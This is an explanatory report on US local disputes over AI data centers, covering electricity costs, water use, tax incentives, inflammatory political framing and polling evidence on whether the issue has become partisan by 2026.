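# Inflammatory framing of AI and data centers: how technology disputes become partisan

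## The dispute over AI data centers and the claim that argument online made it partisan

An AI data center is a building of computer servers, with its own power supply and cooling, where companies train and run artificial intelligence models such as those behind chatbots. Plans to build these centers across the United States have set off disputes over electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. At first the disputes rarely spread beyond the town or county involved. By 2026 candidates for Congress and governor were campaigning on them, sometimes by attacking the other party. One explanation for the change is that hostile rhetoric, social media and signals from party leaders turn a quarrel about land and bills into a test of party loyalty. Another is that politicians have noticed that people do not want to bear the burdens of these centers.

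### What a data center takes and what it brings

The campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most power capacity of the operating sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, which the research group bases on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Amazon owns the chips there, and the AI company Anthropic uses them. The computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, not counting cooling, while San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The first figure is a maximum rather than an average, and about one in five of the group's estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, but the site is plainly on the scale of a large city. Work on the land began in February 2024. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, 18 buildings were running, at a cost of about $39 billion. Another 14 should follow by March 2028, bringing the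 capacity to 1,925 megawatts and the cost to $73 billion.

Data centers of all kinds used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to a Department of Energy figure cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, and are projected to use between 6.7% and 12% in 2028. Households fear they will have to pay for the extra power plants and lines. In Virginia, which has a dense cluster of centers, a study for the state government estimated that household power costs could rise by up to $37 a month by 2040 (reported in Shivaram 2026). Amazon promises in AWS's *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) to cover the cost of any new plants and lines that its Indiana centers need.

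A data center's water use depends heavily on its design. Outside air does most of the cooling at New Carlisle, and Amazon reports that it withdrew about 92 million litres in the whole of Indiana in 2025, roughly 37 Olympic swimming pools. At most 11 of the 18 buildings were running that year. Concern is greater in drought-stricken New Mexico. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reports that farmers and ranchers there fear for their water rights and that an environmental group has challenged permits for wells that would supply a $165 billion complex.

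In return, a county gets a large new taxpayer, though it often discounts the tax. St. Joseph County, which includes New Carlisle, halved the property tax on 870 acres for ten years. The cut was part of a package worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon, according to a county official in Inside Indiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. Even a discounted tax can greatly increase a small county's revenue. Chris Clark, head of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, says in Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) that one center near his home will generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined.

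*How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026) reports that construction takes thousands of workers, while a large data center in operation often employs between a few dozen and a few hundred. Amazon spoke of at least 1,000 jobs in New Carlisle, but the development documents cited in Indiana Public Radio's *Amazon company behind $11 billion St. Joseph County project, Gov. Holcomb announces* showed around 400 full-time positions.

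Clark counts a small workforce as an advantage because it puts no strain on housing or schools. But construction can strain housing. Lake (2026) reports in *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* that thousands of construction workers arrived in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a campus called Hyperion, and that rents rose and some landlords attempted evictions. Local sales tax on the construction also paid for school bonuses, which Meta says topped $50,000 for some teachers. A teacher and a tenant in the parish can therefore disagree about the project for reasons unrelated to party.

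### Who decides, and who takes part

Democrats and Republicans hold nearly all state and federal elected offices in the United States, but land use is mainly a local matter. Towns and counties control it through zoning, the maps and rules that reserve land for housing, farming or industry. A developer who wants to build on farmland must usually ask a council or county board to rezone it at a public hearing, and in many places residents can force a public vote on the question. Many towns elect their councils on ballots without party labels.

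Each state regulates its electric utilities, issues water permits and decides on tax exemptions. It can also override local rules, because towns and counties hold only the powers the state gives them. Congress can override state rules, within the limits of the Constitution. Lawyers call both kinds of override preemption.

The residents who object include conservative ranchers and farmers and left-leaning environmental groups. The developers and the companies that will use the buildings are on the other side. Five of those companies (Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft) expected to put more than $700 billion into US data centers in 2026, according to Levy. Building-trades unions often speak in favor of the projects, sometimes more visibly than the executives do. Utilities gain a huge customer but must find the power to supply it. Governors once courted the industry with tax exemptions,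 but several have since halted the exemptions. The White House under President Donald Trump, a Republican, treats data centers as essential to winning an AI race with China. AI companies have also put tens of millions of dollars into election campaigns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds* (2026).

### From zoning hearings to a national campaign

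Until 2024 the fights were scattered. In August of that year, St. Joseph County approved the New Carlisle campus by seven votes to two. Data Center Dynamics reported that Amy Drake, who voted against it, objected that Amazon would get a huge tax break while homeowners were unlikely to get anything similar. A month later, the council of Peculiar, Missouri, unanimously rejected a proposed center after many residents turned up to complain about noise, light and property values.

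The rush to build data centers began with the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022. By the first half of 2025, the capacity under construction in the main North American markets was more than 60% higher than 18 months earlier, according to Atmos' *Welcome to the Data Center Election*. Protest grew too. Leaders of Sand Springs, Oklahoma, faced public anger after they annexed farmland, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a float in the local Christmas parade that showed a data center with smoke pouring from its roof, looming over a gingerbread house.

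In 2026 data centers became an issue in national politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left, introduced a bill to pause construction of new ones nationwide. Trump reached a deal with large technology companies meant to shield consumers from rising electricity costs, and Lawfare saw the two moves as a sign of urgency at both ends of the political spectrum. Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that by June more than 800 groups in 49 states were opposing about 1,500 planned centers. Over the summer New York's Democratic governor ordered a one-year ban on large centers, and Texas's Republican governor promised to end his state's tax break for them.

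Campaigns in the midterm elections spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). On November 3, Democrats won control of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans. Voters that day also favored limits on data centers in 40 of the 41 local measures counted in Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). Data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, so the national result is weak evidence of what people thought about them.

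### The claim as an argument

Megan Mullin, who teaches public policy at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Teirstein and Yoder that when an issue that unites people across parties attracts broad political attention, "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything else." The claim under examination adds a mechanism to that prediction. It has five premises:

1. Such disputes start without a party label. In Hanover County, Virginia, residents turned out by the hundreds to protest, and one of the organizers, Jennifer Corpus, told Shivaram that the issue had united Republicans and Democrats.
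2. Leaders and activists attach a party label, and they do it through inflammatory framing: they present the issue in terms of moral outrage, threat or blame of an opposing group. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio for the Democrats, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", as Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports. The facts behind such a framing may be true or false.
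3. Social media favors the hostile version. Platforms use engagement ranking, which means that they order a feed by the clicks, replies and shares they predict for each post. If an attack on the other party draws more of these than a post about water permits, more people see the attack.
4. Citizens adopt a position because it is their side's. A politician or prominent commentator gives a signal, which political scientists call an elite cue, and followers take up the position without weighing the project. Opponents may take up the reverse for the same reason.
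5. Policy then follows party lines more than the merits. Two counties with the same land, the same water and the same tax offer would decide differently because different parties govern them.

The conclusion depends on every link in the chain, and evidence for one link is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them. The advertising of 2026, for instance, is good evidence of politicization, the process by which an issue becomes openly contested in politics. But politicization need not divide the parties, because they can compete over who opposes something more strongly. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, at first rejected any moratorium (a temporary legal halt to new projects). He came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent, ABC News reports. The contest was fierce, but it left the candidates' positions closer together.

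The claim that online argument made the dispute partisan holds only if hostile framing moves Democrats and Republicans apart. A post that makes both equally furious at a developer raises opposition without changing the partisan gap, which is the difference between the shares of the two parties who hold a view.

A hearing before a council without party labels will look nonpartisan whatever the people in the room think of each other, so its appearance is weak evidence that the disputes begin as nonpartisan. Better evidence is that members of both parties turn up on the same side.

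The hardest link to observe is the one between hearing a party's position and adopting it. Suppose a Democratic voter hears a Democratic candidate say that a data center will raise electricity bills, and comes to oppose the center. The voter may have followed the party or learned something about bills. A single survey cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment can if it changes only the name of the politician making the statement.

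### The rival account

On the rival account, opposition starts with the harms that local residents expect, and politicians adopt it later because they want to win. People who live near a proposed center expect higher bills, noise, less groundwater, or a tax exemption that others will have to make up for, and they expect to get few of the permanent jobs. The benefits of AI go mostly to users and shareholders elsewhere. Opposing the center is therefore reasonable for voters of any party.

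Several reports describe opposition to data centers that crosses party lines. Teirstein and Yoder describe a backlash over a drying lake and tax breaks among rural conservatives in Box Elder County, Utah, where Trump won nearly 80% of the vote in 2024. In the same month, voters in left-leaning Monterey Park, California, banned data centers over concerns about air, water and health. A Virginia resident told Fortune (2025) that the issue had "never been red versus blue", meaning Republican versus Democratic. In September 2026, well into the campaign, Neuman (2026) still described a divide that cut across the parties in *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics*. Trump's position also complicates the claim that argument online made the dispute partisan, because he has championed the industry throughout, yet majorities in both parties oppose a data center near their homes.

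The rival account can explain at least part of the partisan gap without appealing to cues. Republican officials more often raise tax incentives and strain on the grid, while Democrats focus on environmental damage, according to findings from the monitoring project Data Center Watch that Teirstein and Yoder cite. People with different priorities can judge the same project differently. The lopsided advertising also has an ordinary explanation, since Democrats were out of power in Washington, were campaigning on the cost of living, and opposed a president who was the industry's best-known supporter.

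The rival account is weakest where it relies on the word "expect". Few people have lived beside a thousand-megawatt campus, so most learn how one would affect them from neighbors, advertisements and posts, which also frame the issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, as saying that rural Texans saw the people who were closing their schools "also giving billions to data centers". The complaint is based on a real state tax exemption, projected to cost about $3.3 billion, but it also accuses those in charge. A voter who repeats it could therefore be counted as evidence for either account.

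The two accounts make different predictions. If data centers' effects on residents drive opinion, people in both parties should be more opposed the closer they live to a site, and politicians should change position after the public does. If party loyalty drives opinion, a person's party should predict their view better than their address does, and the gap between the parties should widen after their leaders speak. Each account could be right about a different question. Residents can judge a center across the road by its noise and its effect on their electricity bills. But most people have no experience to draw on when deciding whether the country should build hundreds more, so their party's position is likely to count for more on that question.

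## What makes a framing inflammatory

Most Americans know data centers only from descriptions, and every description leaves something out. Communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent to promote one or more of four things: a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. A rancher would supply all four by telling a county board that a data center will drain the aquifer, that the state caused this by handing out permits too freely, that it wrongs families who have farmed there for generations, and that the board should refuse to rezone the land. A campaign slogan may supply only one and leave listeners to infer the rest.

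### Rewording a fact and choosing a fact

Equivalence framing restates the same fact in different words. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose a program against a disease that threatened 600 lives. Most chose the program that would save 200 people for certain, but few chose it when it was described as one in which 400 would die. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that two Cornell University researchers estimated that data centers paid 38% of the $8.25 billion in grid costs linked to their growth in 2025. Saying that other customers paid 62% gives the same estimate but draws attention to households.

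Emphasis framing gives some facts more prominence than others. The consulting firm Charles River Associates found that data centers had not raised electricity prices nationally, but had helped to raise them in parts of PJM, the grid that serves Ohio, Pennsylvania, Virginia and other states from the Midwest to the Atlantic. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) gave the national finding first and reported a co-author's view that voters' worries may be misplaced. The Dayton Daily News, an Ohio newspaper, put the regional exception in its headline, *Data centers driving up regional electric costs, study finds*, apparently about the same study. Both articles contained both findings, and Ohio readers have good reason to care more about PJM. Nearly all the framing in the dispute is of this kind. Such choices are difficult to call biased, because each version emphasizes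 something true that the other plays down.

### Outrage, threat and blame

A framing is inflammatory, to a greater or lesser degree, if it does any of three things. It may express moral outrage, treating a decision as a violation rather than a bad deal. It may describe the listener's home, livelihood or country as in danger. Or it may blame a group, attributing the harm to the motives of a kind of person, such as billionaires or radicals, instead of to something a particular board or company did.

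Whether a framing is inflammatory does not depend on whether it is true. A calmly worded brochure can overstate the jobs at a data center, and a furious speech can get every number right. Inflammatory framing also differs from incivility, which concerns manners. A resident who swears at the council about a humming generator is uncivil but may be complaining only about the generator. A polished advertisement that accuses the resident of helping a foreign enemy is far more inflammatory, even though it contains no rude words.

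Severe but fair criticism can be hard to distinguish from inflammatory framing. In *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, Harvard researchers Martin and Peskoe accuse utilities of giving data centers special rates and using their monopolies to shift the cost to the public. The charge is serious and assigns blame, but it specifies who did what and how, so a utility could answer it by opening its contracts. Peskoe was more heated in Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*, saying, "We're all paying for the energy costs of the world's wealthiest corporations." The companies' wealth is relevant to whether the arrangement is fair, but it isn't evidence that the arrangement exists. One rough test is to remove the emotive words and the guesses about motive. If the remaining claim could be settled by evidence, the criticism is at least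 arguable, however angry it sounds.

### One figure in four versions

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a convenient example. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (July 2025) put its power need at an estimated 2.2 gigawatts, roughly twice New Orleans's peak use, and the cost of the new power plants and lines at $3 billion. The statements below are invented.

| Version | Statement | What it adds |
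|---|---|---|
| Neutral fact | "The campus will need about 2.2 gigawatts, twice the peak demand of New Orleans." | A sense of scale |
| Cost question | "The campus needs 2.2 gigawatts and $3 billion of new equipment. How much of that will other customers pay?" | A possible problem, with the answer left open |
| Story of villains | "Billionaires are grabbing enough power for two cities and sending your family the bill." | A culprit, a motive and a moral judgment |
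| Story of national betrayal | "Politicians who block these 2.2 gigawatts are handing America's future to Beijing." | A threat to the country and a disloyal group |

Even the neutral version involves a choice, since comparing the campus with all the power plants in Louisiana would make it look smaller. Who pays is a factual question that depends on the terms Meta agreed with the utility, Entergy. People who tell the story with villains assume the answer and attribute it to greed. If the contract turned out to make Meta pay for everything, the factual part of their story would be wrong, though the resentment might remain.

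The $3 billion figure is irrelevant to the story of betrayal, which would be just as effective about a campus a tenth of the size. The story also makes compromise harder, because local officials can bargain over who pays the $3 billion but can't find a middle position between loyalty and treason.

### The hostile frames on each side

Opponents of data centers most often describe them as theft by a small, rich class. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, an article for the left-leaning news site The Intercept, describes voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs" and their "water-sucking, heat-spewing" buildings. Calling the owners "oligarchs" accuses them of holding political power as well as money, and "sucking" makes ordinary industrial water use look like robbery. Journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* presents the industry as an empire. The climate outlet Drilled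 summarizes the book's argument as saying that AI is "a colonial project" that extracts labor, energy, minerals, land and water. Other critics stress danger more than greed. WIRED (2025) reported that more than 230 environmental groups told Congress that AI and data centers were "threatening Americans' economic, environmental, climate and water security".

Supporters of data centers also tell hostile stories, including one that portrays opponents as ignorant or backward. *What's Really Driving Electricity Prices?*, an article from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, calls it a "myth" that data centers are to blame for rising prices and compares the belief to "other far-flung conspiracies". The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained that critics had found "the perfect villain" in a building that combines AI with energy. But its comparison of the critics' claim to "blaming FedEx for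 the cost of gasoline" is vivid without being hostile, because it makes an argument that readers can dispute, namely that restricted supply is at fault.

The other story is about surrender to a foreign rival. The Washington Examiner's *AI data centers spur anger across the political spectrum* is otherwise relaxed in tone, but midway through it the editors placed a link in capital letters stating that China "must not be allowed to win the AI arms race". On this view, a zoning vote in Indiana is part of a contest between great powers, and anyone who votes no is helping China. Some data center supporters go further and accuse opponents of having Chinese backing.

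None of the main villains in these stories is an American political party, so a Republican can resent oligarchs and a Democrat can fear China. The Lexington Institute article describes the myth as spreading in both parties. Such frames start to divide the parties when a speaker ties the villain to one of them, as Sherrod Brown did in Ohio when he made his Republican opponent the face of data centers.

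### Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

In the January 2026 POLITICO poll that Plautz and Marshall describe, Americans' top concerns about data centers were higher electricity prices and blackouts. Support for a local center halved if it would add $10 to monthly bills, so it matters a good deal which side has the facts right.

In principle, a new data center can raise or lower electricity prices. Power plants and lines cost about the same however heavily they are used, so a big new customer can lower other customers' bills by paying a share of that cost. But when spare supply is short, meeting the new demand requires running more expensive plants and building new ones, which can raise bills.

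The first effect seems to have been stronger in recent years, according to Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*. Two of the three economists work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. Companies may choose to build where power is cheap, which would make data centers look like the cause of low prices. To get around this, the economists predicted data center growth from the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. They argue that, after accounting for a state's population and economy, the old plan can have affected electricity prices only through data centers. They estimate that each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%, which adds up to about 6% for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. The highway plan predicts data center growth only weakly, though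 their main test allows for that. They also warn that future shortages could reverse the result.

Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, reached a different answer by linking the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to the prices each utility charged. Household prices rose 2.1%. The effect on overall prices was larger in restructured markets, where competing companies generate the power and utilities mainly deliver it.

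Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania also found a small increase. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that they examined 385 data centers and 42 utilities, and attributed about 4% of the rise in household prices between 2020 and 2025 to data centers. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $1.70 more as a result. For industrial customers, the share of the rise was 15%. These findings fit poorly with a story that casts big technology companies as villains, because the researchers found no discernible increase from those companies' own centers, but did find one from centers that rent space to other businesses. One of the three researchers was in Amazon's scholar program until April 2026, but the group took no research funding from the companies concerned.

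Estimates for wholesale prices, which utilities and other suppliers pay, tend to be higher. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled the grid hour by hour with and without data centers, and found that the centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2% to 6% nationwide. They projected increases for 2028 of about 20% under moderate construction and 50% under heavy use. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) gives other figures from a paper by the same Federal Reserve bank, 6.9% for 2025 and 12.3% for 2028. The forecasts for 2028 therefore range from 12.3% to 50%, which is too wide to support a confident slogan.

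PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks, and customers ultimately bear the cost. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It was $269.92 for the following year, and the next three auctions all ended at $325 or more. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to data centers, Utility Dive (2026) reports. That figure includes charges for the expected demand of unbuilt data centers, so some households are already paying for them.

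During the first seven months of 2026, these charges made up 9% of PJM's wholesale price, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour. If suppliers passed all of it on, a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month. That is six times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate and roughly the increase at which support halved in the poll. How much households actually pay depends on the state. RAP, a group that advises energy regulators, says the evidence of higher bills is strong in the fully restructured parts of PJM: New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland, Ohio, northern Illinois and Washington, D.C. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, household prices rose at close to the national average rate up to 2024.

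The problem may not be limited to PJM. The Cornell researchers estimated that in 2025 data centers raised wholesale prices by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth and by almost 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area, Bot Mutiny reports. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that the researchers also found that lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share of the burden.

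The claim that data centers are raising people's bills is true for many households in PJM but exaggerated as an explanation of rising prices across the country. Calling it a myth is reasonable for the national average up to 2024 but wrong for New Jersey today. Supporters of data centers have stretched the evidence too. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, cites the study by Watten and colleagues to support an assurance brokered by the White House that data centers will not raise bills. But the study's data end in 2024, before PJM's first very high auction price took effect, and the economists caution against assuming that the pattern will last.

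### How much water do they use?

The best-known error in the dispute concerned water. Google had proposed a data center for Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile, and Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population. Andy Masley, a blogger who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, calculated in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025) that this comparison implied each resident used about 0.2 liters a day, less than a person needs to drink.

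Hao (2025) confirmed the mistake and thanked Masley. A Chilean government document had labeled cubic meters as liters, which made the residents' water use look a thousand times smaller than it was. Google's filing listed 169 liters per second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year, which is about 4.5% more than the roughly 5.10 billion liters the residents used in 2019. The corrected sentence states that the data center could use more water than the entire population.

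Masley still objects that 169 liters per second was the most Google could draw, not what it would normally use. A Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of its limit. On that basis, Masley estimates that the Chilean center would have added about 3% to demand on a water system serving 650,000 people. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on how much to discount a permitted maximum, and that companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did in Spain when it sought 48% more water for three existing centers. The phrase "could use" is accurate for a maximum, but a reader may well take it as a forecast.

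Hao corrected a second passage that said AI might "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. That range was for withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, including water later returned. Consumption counts only the water that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. The study behind the passage estimated consumption at about a tenth as much. Much of both the withdrawal and the consumption happens at the power plants that supply the electricity.

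People who play down the problem have exaggerated too. Masley's most popular essay is titled "The AI Water Issue Is Fake". Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes its estimate that all US data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons a day in 2023, or about 0.2% of the fresh water the country consumed. The estimate is good evidence against a national crisis but of little use for judging the effect on any one town. Fengqi You, one of the two Cornell researchers, told WIRED that water was not a nationwide crisis but that AI data centers would be "a big problem" in places already short of it.

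An industry coalition wrote that data centers use less water than America's golf courses. By WIRED's figures, this is true nationally. If each of the country's 16,000 courses used only 100,000 gallons a day, together they would use more than six times as much as the data centers. But the Google data center that uses the most water, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, more than even a golf course with very high water use. The national comparison doesn't help a town decide whether to supply a center like that one.

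The thousandfold claim about Cerrillos was false, but the error came from a mislabeled document, not hostile rhetoric. After the correction, the story of colonial extraction was based on a much smaller number. Water demand comparable to a whole municipality's is still serious in a drought. Google halted the project after a Chilean court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

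### What a single message can change

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) used an online experiment with 2,142 participants in the United States to test whether the choice of facts alone changes opinion. Some participants read a positive text about how AI could reduce energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% with the right policies. Others read a negative text about how adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Half the texts cited a scientist and half a news article. A control group read neither text.

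Participants then answered on scales from −100 to +100. The control group averaged 8.5 on whether AI would be good for the environment. The positive text raised that average by 20.5 points, and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. Opinions about regulation moved much less. The negative text raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of about 42. The positive text lowered it by 4.2 points. The paper's abstract lists this decrease among the findings, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069).

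Support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15.4 points after the positive text. It fell by 6.3 points after the negative text, but this result disappeared without statistical adjustments for participants' characteristics. The positive text and the subsidy were both about energy in buildings, so the larger effect may come from that shared subject rather than from the text's positive tone. Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled refrigerators.

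Neither text was inflammatory, since both gave figures in sober language and blamed nobody. The experiment therefore supports the general idea that emphasis shapes beliefs, but it doesn't show what outrage would add. The messengers were a scientist and a journalist rather than a Democrat and a Republican, so their weak effect is not evidence that party cues are weak. Participants also answered right after reading one side of the case, without seeing an opponent's reply.

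During a campaign, people usually hear competing arguments. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people arguments for and against a plan to manage urban growth, a land-use question similar to a data center rezoning. A strong argument moved opinion when people heard it alone, but strong arguments from both sides largely canceled out. Repeating a weak argument did little to help it. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same researchers separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people then leaned toward the message they had heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but those who had formed a firm opinion at the first hearing tended to keep it.

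By that evidence, the effect of one angry post about a data center should wear off in most readers, especially if they later read a good reply. A hostile frame is more likely to last when people hear only one side, or when they encounter it early and form an opinion immediately.

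## Are Americans divided by party over data centers?

If hostile argument has made data centers a test of party loyalty, Democrats and Republicans should now give pollsters different answers about them. News reports disagree on whether they do. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) called attitudes in July "increasingly sour and politically polarized". Two months later, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) presented a poll on the environmental effects of AI as a rare case of agreement. Both reports can be right, because people use "polarized" in at least five senses.

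### Five kinds of division

The partisan gap is the simplest to measure. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans oppose a data center, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap can exist without a political dispute. For instance, more Republicans than Democrats might enjoy country music, even if no candidate has taken a position on it.

One way to measure politicization, the political fight over an issue, is to count advertisements. By late October 2026, campaigns in the closest races for Congress and governor had aired 579 advertisements that mentioned data centers, nearly all of them negative, according to POLITICO's *Poll* (2026). An issue can become politicized without dividing voters by party. For example, candidates regularly blame each other for high prices, but neither party's voters want high prices.

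Issue polarization occurs when the shares of people strongly in favor and strongly against something both grow while the middle shrinks. This can happen without dividing people by party. If a town's construction workers come to love a project and its neighbors come to hate it, opinion has polarized even if each camp contains as many Democrats as Republicans.

Partisan sorting means that people's views come to match their party's, either because they change their minds or because they change parties. Suppose a county has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 50 in each party oppose data centers. A few years later, 80 of the Democrats and 20 of the Republicans oppose them. The county still has 100 opponents, but Democrats now make up 80% of them instead of 50%. That share is a simple measure of sorting.

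Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other party's supporters, however much or little the two sides disagree on policy. Neighbors from different parties can oppose the same data center and still not want their children to marry someone from the other party. Researchers often measure affective polarization by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, then subtracting each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own.

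### A gap that widened while both groups moved the same way

POLITICO and its polling partner, Public First, repeatedly asked Americans in 2026 about having a data center within three miles of their home. In January, 26% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 33% of those who voted for Kamala Harris opposed one. By July, opposition had risen to 33% of Trump voters and 53% of Harris voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 7 points to 20.

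Opposition rose by 7 points among Trump voters and by 20 among Harris voters, widening the gap between them by 13 points. Both groups moved in the same direction rather than toward opposite poles, and Trump voters were exactly as opposed in July as Harris voters had been in January. This could be the start of a partisan split, or the same change of opinion happening more slowly among Trump voters.

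Between January and July, opposition to a nearby data center became a slightly better predictor of a person's vote. If Harris and Trump voters are about equal in number, as they were in the 2024 vote, Harris voters made up 56% of these opponents in January (33 of every 59) and 62% in July (53 of every 86). Nearly four in ten were still Trump voters in July.

By October, half of all Americans in the POLITICO poll opposed a data center within three miles, up from 28% in January. Later polls may show why Democrats object more than Republicans. If Republicans are also turning against data centers, but more slowly, the gap should narrow once most of the Democrats who will object have done so. It should stay wide or grow if voters are taking sides with their leaders.

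### Other polls found a gap but less widening

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) shows that a large partisan gap already existed in December 2025, when 56% of Republican-leaning voters and 33% of Democratic-leaning voters supported building data centers across the United States, a gap of 23 points. In April 2026, the polling firm tested two versions of the question and found support of 47% to 52% among Republicans and 23% to 24% among Democrats. Support had fallen in both parties, and the gap was between 23 and 29 points. Any increase in the gap was small enough to be due to chance, because the December poll had a margin of error of 2.7 points for the whole sample and a wider one for each party.

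A 23-point gap in December is hard to reconcile with a 7-point gap in January. The difference may be partly because the first figure measures support and the second measures opposition, which can differ a good deal when many people have no firm view. A Democrat who did not support data centers in December might not have said they opposed one until the summer. In that case, some of the widening in the POLITICO poll came from Democrats making up their minds rather than from a growing gap in support. The partisan gap is well established, but the evidence that it widened during 2026 comes mainly from one series.

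Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) covers a similar period with a nationally representative sample of adult citizens. Opposition to new data centers "in their area" rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. In the later survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed, a gap of 15 points. The gap by age was almost as large, with 70% of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over.

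In the same survey, support fell from 21% to 14% as opposition rose by 12 points. The public as a whole moved toward opposition rather than toward both extremes, as it would under issue polarization.

Independents were closer to Republicans in one survey and to Democrats in another. In the Annenberg survey, 53% of independents opposed local data centers, about the same share as Republicans. In April, when Change Research asked about building data centers nationally, 29% to 30% of independents supported it, which put them closer to Democrats than to Republicans.

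In a CNBC poll from October, 80% of Democrats opposed an AI data center near their home and 4% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Support was 20 points higher, at 24%, among Republicans and people who lean Republican. Even among supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement, the voters one would most expect to follow him, more people opposed a data center within 10 miles (40%) than supported it (29%).

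### How the question changes the answer

People are more likely to oppose a data center when asked about one closer to home. In Change Research's April survey, 53% of voters opposed building data centers nationally, 65% opposed them in their local area, and 73% to 74% opposed them on property near their own home. Mentioning AI made much less difference. On the national question, 55% were opposed when data centers were described as powering technologies such as AI, compared with 51% when they were described only as places that store and process data.

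In the December survey, distance affected support for data centers about as much as party did. Republican support fell from 56% for data centers nationally to 47% for local ones, and Democratic support fell from 33% to 24%. Both parties' support therefore fell 9 points, leaving the partisan gap at 23 points. Among all voters, support fell another 13 points for data centers on property near their homes, for a total drop of 22 points from the national level.

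This result partly supports both accounts of the dispute. People in both parties were less willing to accept a data center the closer it would be, as we would expect if they were concerned about noise and water. But party made as much difference to views of local projects as to views of national ones, although we might expect voters to rely on party more when they have no particular site in mind. The distances in the questionnaire were also hypothetical, so a better test would compare people who actually live at different distances from a site.

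Whether the parties agree depends partly on where the data centers would be built. In April, about half of Republicans supported building data centers nationally, but 53% to 55% opposed building them locally, as did 73% to 76% of Democrats. Journalists can therefore report either a partisan disagreement or majority opposition in both parties, depending on which question they cite.

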